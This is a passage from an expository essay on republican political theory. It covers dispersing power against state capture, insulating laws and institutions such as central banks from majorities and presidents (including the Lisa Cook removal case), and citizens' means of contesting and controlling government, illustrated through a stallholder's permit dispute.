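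He argues that this has several consequences. The sponsors of an American bill have to gather a new majority each time, so they add clauses to please hesitant members. The bill may become enormous without anyone checking it against existing law, leaving the courts to resolve the conflicts. Since no one is clearly responsible for a failure, everyone can blame someone else, even when the country nearly defaults on its debts. An American lobby may need to persuade only a few legislators, whereas an Australian one has to win over a party or a senior minister, which is harder to do in secret.

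Australian voters can also choose between programmes, because a party can promise one and carry it out. American candidates cannot promise what Congress will pass, and Pettit thinks this encourages voters to treat parties like sports teams, supporting one and disliking the other.

In the 2024 draft, Pettit offers this explanation "tentatively", subject to empirical checking, and he is most tentative about polarisation. He is right to be cautious, because Australia and the United States differ in many other ways. Australia's compulsory voting, which he proposes as one remedy for American politics, might by itself explain part of the contrast. In a handbook chapter, Bernauer and Vatter report Steffen Ganghof's view that classifying political systems requires considering both how far a system separates powers and how far it concentrates executive power in one person. The American system does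 both, so comparing it with Australia cannot show which one causes the harm.

Parliamentary government is not always moderate either. Pettit notes that a very proportional electoral system, such as Israel's, tends to produce many small parties and therefore many authors. His argument favours parliaments in which one party or a stable coalition can govern, which means accepting that a party with a fifth of the vote may win far less than a fifth of the seats.

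Moderate dispersion also raises a republican concern. A single author is easier to hold responsible, but a faction that takes over the governing party's leadership gains control of the executive and most of the legislature at once. Moderate dispersion therefore relies heavily on the editors, the courts and agencies that are supposed to correct the party in power. It is safe only if that party cannot easily choose their members, cut their funding or abolish them.

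### Dispersion against capture

Bagg also wants to disperse power, but he starts from the problem of state capture rather than from freedom. *Fighting Power with Power* (Bagg 2021) defines state capture as the use of public power to serve a faction or a private interest at the public's expense. The term covers everything from apartheid to an inspector who takes bribes. Bagg deliberately leaves "the public interest" undefined because, he argues, people with different theories of it can still recognise many clear violations. His *How Should We Think About Democracy?* describes concentrated power as what democracy's enemies have in common, and acknowledges that others would put non-domination at the centre instead.

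The two accounts differ on the case of a kindly master, such as an official who has unchecked power but uses it only for the public good. On Bagg's account, this official has not captured anything, though Bagg would see a serious risk that the official or a successor eventually will. On Pettit's account, people under the official are already unfree because the official's power is unchecked.

In *Democracy and the Dispersion of Power*, Bagg considers how long a failure lasts, which the arithmetic of checks leaves out. A captured institution is less dangerous when someone outside it has the means to take it back. Bagg compares three institutions that can all go wrong. Senior scientists choose their successors and can pass on their prejudices, but science has no single centre, so dissenters have been able to find posts somewhere and gain influence. A civil service has a centre, but voters can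 replace the politicians in charge of it. A state run by a self-selecting elite of supposedly able officials has neither remedy.

He does not conclude that more centres are always better. Oligarchies have often had several centres of power, all controlled by the same class. Membership of that class is a shared cause, like the one in the earlier example, that can disable every check at once.

This makes Bagg warier of regional autonomy than most defenders of dispersion are. Under slavery and then segregation, white Southerners invoked states' rights against Washington. Federal intervention, from Reconstruction after the Civil War to the Voting Rights Act of 1965, centralised some political power. But it also made it much harder for millions of white people to exercise power over millions of Black people, so Bagg counts its overall effect as a dispersal. Pettit's theory also supports federal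 intervention, but on the ground that slavery and segregation are plain cases of domination. His dispersion condition is about legal powers, and by that condition alone the states simply lost some of theirs, whereas Bagg weighs public and private power together from the start.

Their recommendations differ more over government agencies. Pettit values electoral commissions and statistics bureaus for their independence from politicians. Bagg worries that officials shielded from politics may still rely on information from the companies they regulate, and come to see the world as those companies do. So he wants organised opposition inside the regulatory process. Government might pay the costs of outside groups that successfully challenge a regulator, or employ professional contrarians.

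Bagg also proposes juries of randomly selected citizens to review particular decisions, such as large mergers or defence contracts worth more than a billion dollars. The agency that made the decision would have to defend it against opponents, and the jury could approve it, reject it or send it for further review. A company cannot spend years befriending jurors when no one knows who they will be, so the jury would have some independence that a second panel of experts from the same profession would lack. But jurors would know little about the subject, and if only the company can afford good experts, they will hear its side argued far better than the other. Bagg therefore wants public support for the weaker side.

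He would sometimes give the state more to do. On health care, he argues that the American system of regulated private insurance has given companies many chances to shape policy for their own benefit. Public provision may be easier to monitor, because everyone uses the service and knows whom to blame when it is bad. He does not claim that this settles which system is best, and he warns against giving too many resources to a state that is already more powerful than its opponents.

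Bagg and Pettit differ most on private wealth. Bagg (2024), in *The Dispersion of Power*, the book that grew out of the dissertation, holds that elections prevent the worst tyranny but cannot achieve popular rule. To protect public power from the rich, he would supplement constitutional limits with action against monopolies, support for organisations such as unions that can oppose wealthy interests, and continuing redistribution. Pettit gives the state some of the same tasks, but when he compares constitutions he concentrates on how legislatures and executives work, which Bagg says little about.

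The review *Avoiding Capture* describes this as a gap in the book. America's staggered elections and weak parties may themselves create openings for the rich, and a more centralised system with stronger parties might close some of them. This argument resembles Pettit's case for Australia, and it suggests that even someone who cares only about capture has reason to study electoral rules.

Other critics doubt that Bagg's remedies are safe or achievable. Gandhi (2024), in *Resisting 'State Capture' as a Democratic Priority*, argues that they are circular, because a government would need broad popular power behind it to break up monopolies and redistribute wealth, yet those measures are supposed to create that power. He also fears that a loose definition of capture would let politicians use the charge against their opponents. A republican should share this fear, because a vague offence of capture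 would be an open threat in Gowder's sense.

Michael Munger, reviewing the book for the Independent Institute, goes further and argues that private interests are certain to capture a state that can reorganise industries and adjust everyone's wealth, because controlling it is so valuable. Bagg had already answered a version of this objection. He argues that a smaller state would still enforce property and contracts, so the wealthy would still have reason to capture it, and there would be less to stop them from growing strong enough to do so.

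Munger seems too certain, because fixed rules can limit these powers as they limited the head of the permit office. An official who must send the same payment to every adult has almost no favors to sell, unlike one who can choose which companies to break up.

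## Insulating laws and public bodies from majorities and officeholders

A rule that sends every adult the same payment limits officials only while it is in force. A party that won the next election by one seat could repeal it and let a minister decide whom to pay. It could also keep the rule but put the minister in charge of the list of eligible adults. Republicans want to make both moves difficult. "Insulation" can mean protecting the rule from majorities by making it hard to change, or protecting the list from officeholders by giving it to someone the minister cannot direct.

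| | Entrenched basic law | Body at arm's length from politicians |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Voting rights, free speech, the structure of government | Particular decisions, such as interest rates or electoral boundaries |
| From whom | Bare majorities of voters or legislators | Presidents, ministers and legislators in office |
| Usual devices | Supermajorities, bills of rights, second chambers | Fixed terms, limits on dismissal, protected budgets |
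| Main danger | A minority can keep a bad law in force | Officials can serve themselves or an industry and stay in post |

### Basic law and bare majorities

Pettit's counter-majoritarian condition requires that certain basic laws be hard for a bare majority to change, because a majority can dominate a minority just as a monarch can. If 51 legislators out of 100 could redraw the electoral map, close opposition newspapers and dismiss judges in one afternoon, everyone else would keep their votes, newspapers and courts only because the 51 let them.

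A supermajority rule requires, say, two-thirds of legislators to agree, so the governing party usually has to persuade some of its opponents. A bill of rights lists things that ordinary laws may not do, and in many countries judges can strike down a law that does them. A second chamber adds another veto, which is most useful when the chamber is elected by different voters or at a different time. Some constitutions require two votes with an election in between, which gives opponents time to organise and supporters time to change their minds.

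These devices also make mistakes harder to correct. Suppose a legislature of 100 can put a law into the constitution by a simple majority but needs two-thirds to take it out. 51 legislators can entrench a bad law, and 34 can keep it there after the other 66 have turned against it. Requiring two-thirds to put a law in would prevent this, but would not help people living under rules that an earlier generation entrenched. Amending the United States Constitution takes the agreement of three-quarters of the states, so thirteen states can block an amendment. The thirteen least populous states contain less than 5 per cent of the population.

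A minority that can block a majority might also dominate it. It cannot make laws of its own, which reduces the risk, but keeping an old law in force can be as oppressive as passing a new one. American slaveholders and segregationists relied on such checks on the majority as well as on states' rights, and for most of 150 years the Supreme Court let them. The British Parliament, which faced far fewer checks, voted to end slavery in most of its empire in 1833, more than thirty years before the United States abolished it. The comparison is imperfect because slaveholders had far more influence in American politics than in British politics.

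The case for insulating laws from majorities is strongest for laws that keep other laws open to change, such as those protecting elections, free speech and access to the courts. A minority that loses the right to vote cannot try again next year, as the losing side in a vote on taxes can. The case is much weaker for laws that settle who owns what, because entrenching them mainly protects whoever was better off at the time.

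### Decisions Pettit would take away from politicians

Entrenchment doesn't help with decisions that governments have to make all the time, such as where to build a prison. In *Depoliticizing Democracy*, Pettit (2004) proposes giving some of these decisions to bodies at arm's length from elected politicians. He argues that politicians who want to be re-elected will sometimes neglect the common good, even if they care about it.

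Pettit's clearest case is the drawing of electoral boundaries, where legislators would have a stake in their own decisions. Many countries leave the job to an electoral commission, which has to justify its decisions under guidelines that all parties have accepted. Parliament keeps ultimate authority over the commission but doesn't make its decisions, which Pettit calls "hands-off control". He would extend the idea to public spending. Governments have reason to favour marginal seats, so a commission might have to approve any large expenditure that benefits one.

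Criminal sentencing raises a different problem, which Pettit calls popular passion. Suppose community service is the usual sentence for minor crimes and works well. Sooner or later, someone who received it will commit a terrible crime that a prison term would have prevented. An opposition politician can then win votes by demanding harsher sentences, even if these would cost a great deal and do nothing to reduce crime. Pettit gives the example of the 1988 American presidential election, in which George Bush attacked Michael Dukakis, the governor of Massachusetts, over a crime Willie Horton committed while on furlough under a state prison programme. The state's crime figures compared well with those elsewhere. Pettit wants a commission of experts and members of the public to write sentencing guidelines and judge any change by its total costs and benefits.

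Pettit thinks moral ideals can distort policy in a similar way. Many people who are asked whether to legalise prostitution will instead answer whether they approve of it. A ban may leave prostitutes with less protection from abuse and disease, but a politician can present any other policy as an endorsement of prostitution. Pettit sees the same pattern in drug policy, and again proposes a forum of experts and ordinary people to offer guidelines.

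Finally, public decisions need protection from lobbies. A new airport may help many people slightly and hurt a few badly, and those few have the strongest reason to organise. As a remedy, Pettit suggests the deliberative opinion poll, devised by the political scientist James Fishkin. About three hundred randomly chosen people meet, study the question and discuss it before giving their opinions, so the government learns what informed citizens think as well as what the loudest lobby wants.

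These proposals are not equally strong. A districting commission keeps legislators from drawing their own districts, and hardly anyone would defend their interest in doing so. But in the sentencing and prostitution examples, Pettit assumes that the more lenient policy serves the common good, and therefore that voters who oppose it are mistaken. Voters may disagree about how much punishment a crime deserves, or whether the law should discourage conduct they think wrong. A commission that counts only costs and benefits has already taken a side on these questions. The deliberative poll largely avoids this problem because it asks citizens for their judgement, although whoever writes the briefing papers can influence their answers.

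### Why governments insulate central banks

Pettit's "outstanding example" of a decision that politicians should not make is setting interest rates. When a central bank cuts rates, firms borrow more and hire more people fairly soon, but much of the rise in prices comes later. A government that controlled rates could cut them six months before an election, benefit from the new jobs before the vote, and face the inflation afterwards.

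A well-meaning government with no election in sight has a related problem, which economists call time inconsistency. Suppose it scores each year's results, in invented units, as

4 × (actual inflation − expected inflation) − ½ × (actual inflation)².

The first term represents the benefit of unexpected inflation. If prices rise faster than workers and firms expected when they agreed on wages, labour becomes cheaper and firms hire more people. The second term represents the harm that inflation does.

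If everyone expects zero inflation and the government delivers it, the score is 0. If the government delivers 4 per cent instead, the score is 16 − 8 = 8, so it has a reason to break its promise. But workers and firms can predict this and add 4 per cent to wages in advance, so 4 per cent inflation now scores −8. Returning to zero would be worse, at −16, because wages would be too high and firms would lay people off. The government ends up with inflation and no extra jobs, and would have done better if it had been able to make a believable promise of zero.

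Handing monetary policy to an independent central bank can make a promise of low inflation believable, but only if the bank dislikes inflation more than the government does or has a target it must meet. A central banker who judged results the same way as the government would have the same trouble making the promise believable.

American leaders faced a cruder version of the problem in the eighteenth century. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts recounts how the Continental Congress printed so much money during the Revolutionary War that its currency became nearly worthless. Congress then chartered a bank whose directors answered only to private shareholders. Alexander Hamilton wanted the same arrangement for the national bank of 1791 because he feared even a suspicion of political manipulation would ruin its credit.

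### How a central bank stays answerable

Congress created the Federal Reserve, the present US central bank, in 1913. By law it must pursue "maximum employment, stable prices, and moderate long-term interest rates". The president nominates its seven governors and the Senate confirms them. They serve staggered fourteen-year terms, and the president can remove them only "for cause". If every governor served a full term, one seat would open every two years, so a president would fill two seats in four years and need a second term to choose a majority. In practice governors often leave early. Lisa Cook first joined the board in 2022 to finish the last two years of Janet Yellen's term.

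The Federal Reserve also sets its own budget, so Congress cannot pressure it to cut interest rates by withholding money. Congress can still question its leaders. Kevin Warsh, for example, made his first appearance as chair before the House Committee on Financial Services in July 2026 (Williams, 2026, *Fed Chair Warsh delivers House testimony*). Legislators at these hearings can demand explanations and embarrass the chair, but they cannot dictate rates.

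Members of Congress can change the law if they are unhappy enough with the Federal Reserve. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), Congress could list the acceptable grounds for dismissing a governor, or let the president dismiss governors at will. The Federal Reserve's independence rests on an ordinary statute, so it is well insulated from the president but much less so from Congress.

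Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, set out in *Unelected Power* (2018) when a legislature may legitimately give a decision to a body insulated from elected politicians. The legislature must be able to state the goal clearly enough to tell whether the body is meeting it, and the public's preference for that goal must be fairly settled. Politicians' promises to pursue the goal must lack credibility, since otherwise they could keep the job themselves. There must be good reason to expect the body's tools to work. The body must not have to make major choices about who gains and who loses, which Tucker reserves for elected politicians. He also wants a legislature capable of overseeing the body, published principles for how the body will use its discretion, and rules settled in advance for emergencies that its powers do not cover.

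Keeping inflation low meets most of these conditions. The Federal Reserve's mandate is harder to fit because stable prices and maximum employment can conflict. When they do, its officials decide how many people should lose their jobs to bring prices under control. Higher interest rates also help savers and hurt people with variable-rate mortgages. Britain leaves less to its central bank, since the government sets the inflation target and the Bank of England chooses the interest rate to meet it. This is closer to what Pettit means by popular control, although somebody still has to decide how fast to return to the target after a shock.

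### The attempt to remove Lisa Cook

In August 2025, Donald Trump became the first president to try to fire a governor of the Federal Reserve, Lisa Cook. The director of a federal housing agency had posted a letter on social media accusing her of mortgage fraud in 2021, before she joined the board. Cook denies the charge and argues that the president wants to force the Fed to lower interest rates. In *Letter to Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook*, Trump (2025) told her that the law allowed him to remove her "at my discretion, for cause". If the president alone decides what counts as cause, requiring cause does not limit his power to remove governors.

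The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in June 2026 that Cook could stay in office while she fought the dismissal in court. It held that judges may review a president's claim to have cause. The government had argued that almost any concern about a governor's conduct or competence was enough, while Cook had argued for a short list of grounds such as neglect of duty. The majority rejected both positions and said the threshold was substantial and depended partly on how serious the misconduct was and how closely it related to the governor's work. It did not decide whether the alleged fraud would qualify, and ruled for Cook because the president had not given her proper notice and a chance to respond.

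Roberts's main argument will be familiar to republicans. If any past misstep could justify a dismissal, governors would vote with that threat in mind. A president could then influence interest rates without firing anyone.

On the same day, the Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could fire a member of the Federal Trade Commission at will. Roll Call's *Supreme Court stops Trump firing of Fed board member* (2026) reports that the decision also effectively removes protection against such firing from other bodies, such as the Federal Election Commission. Roberts held that the Constitution gives executive power to a single president. He treated the central bank as an exception largely because the early national banks had also been independent.

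Non-manipulability would support drawing the line differently. A president has at least as much reason to pressure the officials who enforce campaign finance rules as those who set interest rates, and his conflict of interest is clearer with campaign finance. One argument for the majority's position is that voters can hold a president responsible for officials he can fire. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that some decisions should depend on judgement and expertise as well as on who holds office.

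The White House then renewed its effort to remove Fed governor Lisa Cook with a letter of 5 August 2026 that gave her 21 days to answer the allegations (Central Banking, *Trump renews push to sack Fed governor Lisa Cook*). In October, Trump created a committee to investigate her (PBS News, *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook*, 2026). Its members are his chief economic adviser, his choice to head the employment discrimination agency and his choice for labour secretary (ABC News, *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing*, 2026). In November, Cook's lawyer said that she would not attend a hearing planned for December, calling the committee a façade for a decision already made.

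The committee may satisfy the requirement of notice and a hearing, but it is a weak check because all three members owe their positions to the person bringing the charge. The courts are a much stronger check because the president can't dismiss their judges. Some power of removal is still necessary. Without it, a governor who really had committed a serious fraud could stay in office until 2038.

### Equal votes and insulated judgement

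Richard Bellamy, himself a republican, thinks insulation undermines republican aims. In *The forms of political constitutionalism* (2007), he starts from the old maxim that those in power should "hear the other side". He argues that a balance of power encourages people to give one another's views and interests equal consideration, and that separating power removes that incentive. He applies this criticism to judicial review and to attempts to take politics out of public deliberation.

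Suppose a city council is considering a ban on street music, which a small immigrant community plays at its festivals. If the governing party may need that community's votes at the next election, it has good reason to listen and perhaps exempt the festivals. But if everyone expects a court to settle the matter, councillors can vote for a popular ban and leave the judges to undo it, and the musicians will spend their money on a lawyer when they might have looked for allies.

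This works only for groups whose votes somebody needs. Black citizens in the segregated American South often could not vote, and a small, unpopular group may be of no use to any coalition. Civic republicans can defend judicial review for such cases, but the Supreme Court's long tolerance of segregation supports Bellamy's doubts about relying on judges. Courts seem most useful to his project when they protect voting and free speech, because these give politicians a reason to listen to everyone else.

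In *Competing for Liberty* (2012), the political theorist Nadia Urbinati objects to Pettit's kind of republicanism as a whole, arguing that it competes with democracy. Democrats value an equal share in making the laws as a form of freedom in itself. Those who value democracy mainly as protection against domination can treat it as one safeguard among several, and may favor giving judges and experts more power whenever that seems to protect people better.

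Pettit concedes that if democracy means carrying out a people's collective will, then taking decisions away from their representatives is undemocratic. But he prefers to define democracy as government guided by the reasons that citizens accept as relevant when they argue about policy. Elections help to find policies that such reasons support, but they also let through policies that serve only a majority or a well-connected elite, so a democracy needs other institutions to catch those. On this definition, an electoral commission can make a country more democratic.

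But people may accept the same reasons and still weigh them differently. Almost everyone agrees that jobs and stable prices both matter, but this agreement doesn't settle how much of one to give up for the other, so whoever decides that is exercising power. Pettit allows that citizens may agree on a procedure for such cases, such as a vote, an impartial committee or a lottery. That is a good answer if citizens had an equal say in choosing the procedure and can later choose another. Otherwise, Urbinati's objection stands. Pettit's later requirement that citizens share equally in control partly answers the objection, but it also makes insulation harder to justify.

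### Whom insulation leaves in charge

A body that politicians cannot control may still be open to influence from the rich. President Andrew Jackson vetoed a new charter for the Second Bank of the United States in 1832, objecting to laws that "make the rich richer and the potent more powerful". Private shareholders chose twenty of the bank's twenty-five directors. Today, commercial banks own the regional Federal Reserve banks, whose representatives help to set interest rates.

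Roberts replies that Jackson's victory was a disaster. For almost eighty years the country had no central bank to lend to sound institutions in a crisis, and it had repeated panics. The last, in 1907, caused about 2,000 firms and 130 banks to fail. This history is a strong argument for having a central bank and a fair one for keeping presidents from directing it, but it does not show that bankers should help to run it.

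John McCormick, a political theorist who draws on Machiavelli, thinks people in modern republics have forgotten that rich citizens are themselves a danger. *Republican Constitutionalism* (Vergara, 2022) describes McCormick's proposal for a People's Tribunate, modelled partly on the Roman tribunes. Its members would be fifty-one non-wealthy Americans chosen by lottery. Each year they could veto one law, one executive order and one Supreme Court decision, and start impeachment proceedings against one official in each branch of government. They could also call referendums.

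The tribunate would be an insulated body, since its members would not owe their places to voters or donors. McCormick and Pettit therefore disagree partly about whom public bodies most need protection from. Like Bagg's randomly chosen jurors, the tribunes would be hard to buy in advance but would have little expertise.

Vergara argues that Pettit's theory would treat redistribution as domination of the rich, because it goes against their interests and opinions. This seems mistaken, because on Pettit's later view a tax need not dominate people who share equally in control of the state. Her other criticism is better. She says that in Pettit's scheme judges and technical officials do the checking, while ordinary citizens have to stay vigilant and alert these officials to abuses. People with lawyers and spare time will do that far more effectively than people without them.

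Vergara also doubts that entrenched rights are enough to help the poor. South Africa's post-apartheid constitution promised access to adequate housing and sufficient food. She cites 2017 figures showing that white people, about 9 per cent of the population, still owned 72 per cent of private farmland, and that more than half the country lived in poverty. We can't tell from these figures how much worse things would have been without the constitution, but they fit a general weakness of entrenchment, which is better at stopping a government from doing something than at making it act.

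Vergara would give local councils of ordinary citizens the power to initiate and repeal laws and to recall representatives. She would also entrench limits on private wealth in the constitution. An office chosen by lot would enforce the councils' decisions and investigate corruption. If another branch of government disagreed with the penalty the office recommended, the whole office would pass final judgement in a mass trial. Republicans should worry about this, because the office would be deciding a case it had brought itself. McCormick has gone further and proposed popular trials in which rich citizens and officials convicted of corruption could face the death penalty, from which the poor would be exempt.

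### Capture and correction

A fourteen-year term protects an honest central bank governor from a president who wants low interest rates before an election, but it also protects a governor who has come to see the economy as bankers do. No one can write a rule that protects only the honest governor, because whoever decided which governors were honest would control the bank. Judges and auditors pose the same problem, as would independent evaluators inside an AI company.

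Letting politicians overrule an insulated body, but only publicly, is one way to ease the problem. Canada's finance minister can order the central bank to change its monetary policy, but the order must be in writing, specific and public. A minister who used this power would have to defend the decision to voters and investors, which private pressure on the governor would not require. This makes secret manipulation harder and leaves a way to correct a serious mistake. The requirement to act publicly does little to restrain a government whose supporters want it to take over the bank.

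Entrenched laws also need a way to be revised. Machiavelli wanted republics to renew themselves at least every ten years. The Marquis de Condorcet's constitutional plan for revolutionary France, which Vergara discusses, called for revising the constitution every twenty years, or sooner if a majority of local assemblies agreed. Regular revision would stop one generation from binding all later ones, but it would also give any faction that was strong in a revision year a chance to rewrite the basic law for its own benefit.

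Both remedies apply to a whole policy or constitution, so they do little for an individual whom an insulated body has treated badly. That person needs a way to challenge the decision without first winning an election.

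## Contestation and popular control

Suppose the city council has adopted the rule that the restaurant owners wanted, which allows only people who have lived in the city for ten years to sell food from a stall. Leila, a citizen who moved there four years ago, applies for a permit anyway. She has a hygiene certificate and has found a vacant pitch twelve metres from the junction. The permit office turns her down and explains why in writing.

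Leila cannot run her stall because a rival trade got the rule it wanted, yet no official has abused a power. The council published the rule in advance, a separate office applied it, and a court would agree that the office read it correctly. The clerk had no choice about the result. The three conditions do not require anyone to hear Leila's objection.

In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, Pettit (2019) explains how a state can dominate people even if none of its officials does. An official dominates someone only if he can interfere or not as he pleases. A judge who would lose her post for refusing to apply a law does not have that freedom, but the law itself may have developed without regard to the people who live under it. Preventing domination therefore requires giving citizens some power over the laws as well as taking arbitrary power away from each official.

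### Authors and editors

Leila could wait for the next election, but newcomers are a small part of the electorate and most voters will never want a food stall. Pettit concedes that elections allow some policies that serve only a majority or a few insiders.

Pettit (2002), in *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, therefore gives the people two roles in making government follow public reasons, the considerations that everyone accepts as relevant to policy. At elections they act together as authors of policy, and at other times they act separately as its editors, like newspaper staff who send back an article that isn't good enough. An editor does not need a majority, so Leila can start a challenge on her own.

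In *Freedom and Political Form*, the political theorist Roland Axtmann (2019) criticizes Pettit for removing the people from democratic theory as an actor that can transform society. He traces this to the tradition Pettit draws on, in which Cicero wanted the Senate to direct public affairs and Roger Sherman, one of the framers of the United States Constitution, wanted the people to have as little as possible to do with government.

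An idea can outlive the prejudices of its early supporters, so this history does not settle much. Axtmann's complaint about what an editor can achieve is stronger. Leila may get the residence rule withdrawn, but a power to object does little for people who need a new law, such as tenants with no legal protection from eviction. Pettit would have them rely on elections, which will help them only if wealthy opponents have not already won over the candidates.

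### How a complaint can fail

In *Republicanism*, Pettit says that to contest a decision, people need reasons they can challenge, a channel open to all, and a forum that can change the decision. Leila could lose her case if any one of these were missing.

Whether the council gives Leila reasons she can challenge depends on how it decides. Pettit contrasts bargaining, in which members trade votes for whatever they can get, with debate, in which they must defend their proposals on grounds that others can recognise. If the councillor for the restaurant district won the vote by promising a colleague a car park, Leila has no argument to answer. If the rule's supporters had to justify it, they might say that it protects public health, and she could reply that the hygiene certificate already does this and that living somewhere for ten years does not make anyone more hygienic.

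Pettit expects embarrassment to help enforce debate, because a representative who can defend a measure only by saying that it benefits his own supporters will invite ridicule. That seems optimistic in places where politicians win votes by boasting of such favours. Stuart White argues in Democratic Audit's *Taking democracy seriously demands that we identify and address the danger* (2014) that a bill of rights gives people a reference point for their challenges, because it records some of citizens' permanent shared interests. Leila could begin her challenge by citing a right to equal treatment, but the council could still defend the rule with a reason too vague to test, such as the character of the neighbourhood.

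She also needs a channel that she can afford to use. Suppose a lawyer would charge her 2,000 dollars for an appeal. She expects to make 3,000 dollars from the stall in the year the permit lasts and thinks she has an even chance of winning, so the appeal is worth about 1,500 dollars to her. She will sensibly give up, and the city will record no complaint. If forty people in her position shared the lawyer, each would pay 50 dollars and the appeal would be well worth making. Associations and public advocates matter because they can pursue complaints that no individual could afford to pursue alone. A channel can also fail because stallholders fear that the office will delay the next renewal of anyone who complains.

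If Leila reaches a tribunal, its powers matter as much as its fairness. A tribunal that can only consider whether the office applied the rule correctly will have to dismiss her appeal, because the office did apply it correctly. A panel of the councillors who voted for the rule would be judging its own work. An ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints against government, might agree that the rule is unfair but could only publish a report, which the council could ignore. Leila needs an impartial body that can examine the rule itself and either set it aside or make the council reconsider it. This could be a court, with the drawbacks of judicial review, or a jury of citizens.

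Even an ideal forum might rule against Leila, since the right to contest a decision does not guarantee that she will win. Pettit holds that citizens who lose in a legitimate state should continue their opposition within the system, which for him includes civil disobedience. Leila could sell soup without a permit in full view of the inspectors and accept the fine, which would challenge the rule without denying the state's power to punish her.

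### From influence to control

In the 2019 chapter, Pettit imagines a small committee that governs the whole country and treats everyone as well as Leila could wish. Its members consider only options that they can defend with public reasons, and they choose among them by a method that they can defend in the same way. He concludes that citizens would have no complaint about the decisions but would have one about the committee, whose members are kindly masters because nothing forces them to keep deciding this way. He would add elections, audits, courts and protest, all equally accessible to everyone, until the members found it very hard to decide in any other way.

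Citizens would then have control in the sense of Pettit's 2012 book, because they would influence the government and so give it a direction they could accept. He rejects two more ambitious ideas of control, one based on individual consent and the other on the people ruling as a single body. If every law needed everyone's consent, one objector could block any law. Consenting once to be ruled would not protect people either, just as a foreigner who agreed to become a slave in order to live in Rome was still a slave. And if the people gave orders as a single body, anyone who disagreed with the majority would live under someone else's will. Pettit thinks an equal share in control is the most anyone can claim without seeking power over others.

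Pettit (2013), in *Democratic control*, a chapter of *On the People's Terms*, requires the people's influence to be individualised, unconditioned and efficacious.

Influence is individualised when every citizen has an equal share in it, meaning that everyone can take part with equal ease and every vote has the same value. A law that makes voters show papers that poor people often lack fails this requirement. A "sticky minority" also lacks an equal share. In a commentary on Pettit's theory, the IEET, a technology and ethics think tank, describes this as a group, such as a religious or ethnic minority, that the majority repeatedly outvotes.

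Equal votes in equal districts may still give groups of the same size unequal power. Dzoba borrows an example from Jonathan Still, a theorist of political equality, in which a city elects five councillors from five districts of 20,000 voters. Two rival groups have 36,000 voters each. One has 12,000 in each of three districts, so it wins three seats and controls the council. The other has 7,000 in each of four districts and 8,000 in the fifth, and wins no seats. Dzoba recommends ranked-choice voting in districts with several seats. If the whole city elected its five councillors together by this method, a candidate would need just over a sixth of the vote, and each group could expect at least two seats.

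Influence is unconditioned when it does not depend on anyone else's willingness to let it work. A governor might follow the opinion polls faithfully because he enjoys being popular. Policy would then match public opinion, but he rather than the public would control it, because he could stop following the polls whenever he liked. A media owner has the same kind of control if legislators follow the polls only when she approves. An observer cannot detect this problem from how often governments do what the public wants, and has to find out what would happen if the governor or the owner changed their mind.

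### The tough-luck test

Influence is efficacious when it is strong enough to prevent domination. Every government keeps some discretion, so Pettit needs a way to tell when a government has too much.

Pettit proposes the "tough-luck test". Any government will sometimes raise your taxes or approve a building that lowers the value of your house. If you share equally in an effective system of control, he argues, you can regard such a decision as you would a natural accident, because nobody was in a position to disregard you. Without such a system, you have reason to resent the decision as the work of a hostile or indifferent will. In *The what, the why and the how of democracy*, Pettit (2025) says that a government can pass the test and still have some discretion, provided that it is suitably constrained and citizens will resist if it oversteps.

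The test concerns what people have reason to feel, which may differ from what they actually feel. Someone who is content under a benevolent dictator has reason for resentment but feels none, and a bad loser may resent a fair defeat. A survey of public satisfaction therefore cannot show whether a government passes the test.

A record of wins and losses is better evidence. If newcomers to Leila's city had an even chance of winning each decision, the probability of losing ten separate decisions in a row would be about one in a thousand. Newcomers who did lose all ten would be right to look for another explanation. But a party that wants to abolish all taxes will also lose every time, and the system may have treated it fairly. To tell these cases apart, someone has to examine how officials reached the decisions and whether they would have accepted the same arguments from another group.

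### Standby control and the kinds of lever

Most citizens never sue the government or march against it. Pettit thinks they may still control it, as a newspaper editor controls articles that she prints unchanged. She could have rejected them, so she shares responsibility for them with their writers. Some writers will also have cut a doubtful paragraph because they knew she would object. In his 2024 draft paper, Pettit calls this virtual or standby control. He considers it even more important than active control, because officials who know that people can challenge them will censor themselves.

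A lack of challenges doesn't show whether people have standby control. If nobody appeals against permit decisions, the stallholders may be content, or they may have learned that appealing is useless. Standby control exists only if a challenge would work, officials know that it would, and someone is paying enough attention to bring it in time. The best evidence is what happened to the last few people who complained. If their appeals took three years and never changed a decision, officials have little reason to worry about the next one.

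Pettit uses the term "levers" for the means of control. Citizens use some of them directly, such as voting and protest, while others work indirectly, as when an inspectorate acts on citizens' behalf. In *Democracy*, Pettit (2024) sorts these levers into three kinds.

| Kind of lever | What it does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Disciplinary | Constrains officials from within the system of government | Rule-of-law requirements, two legislative chambers, constitutional rights, questioning in parliament, a professional civil service |
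| Contestatory | Lets citizens, or bodies acting for them, oppose what officials do or propose | Lawsuits, street protests, criticism in the media, pressure groups, citizens' assemblies |
| Selectional | Determines who holds office | Elections to the legislature, transparent appointment of judges and central bankers |

Pettit would not have citizens elect judges or central bankers, because the need to please voters could conflict with their duties. He admits that elections may not select the best legislators either, but he values elections partly because they commit all parties to free speech and free association, which protesters and litigants also depend on.

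In the 2025 lecture notes, Pettit arranges the levers differently. Checks and balances and the rule of law now make a government *controllable*, and citizens control it through contestation and selection. This arrangement fits Leila's case better. The city's government was highly controllable, because rules bound every official she dealt with and each public body had another to check it. But she could not control the government herself, because no forum could review the residence rule.

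### Screens and sanctions

Citizens' means of control will work better if most officials do their jobs honestly without constant supervision. David Hume advised people designing a constitution to assume the worst of everyone who would hold power under it. Brennan (2000) quotes his maxim that "every man ought to be supposed a knave" when discussing who will guard the guardians in *Trust, Adjudication and the Quis Custodiet Problem*. In chapter 7 of *Republicanism*, Pettit warns that institutions built on this assumption can make honest officials worse.

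He distinguishes sanctions from screens. A sanction changes what an official stands to gain or lose, as when a city fines an inspector for taking a bribe or publicly commends an honest one. A screen changes who makes a decision or what options they have. For example, a city can keep restaurant owners off the licensing committee, or draw lots to decide which stalls to inspect so that inspectors can't choose them.

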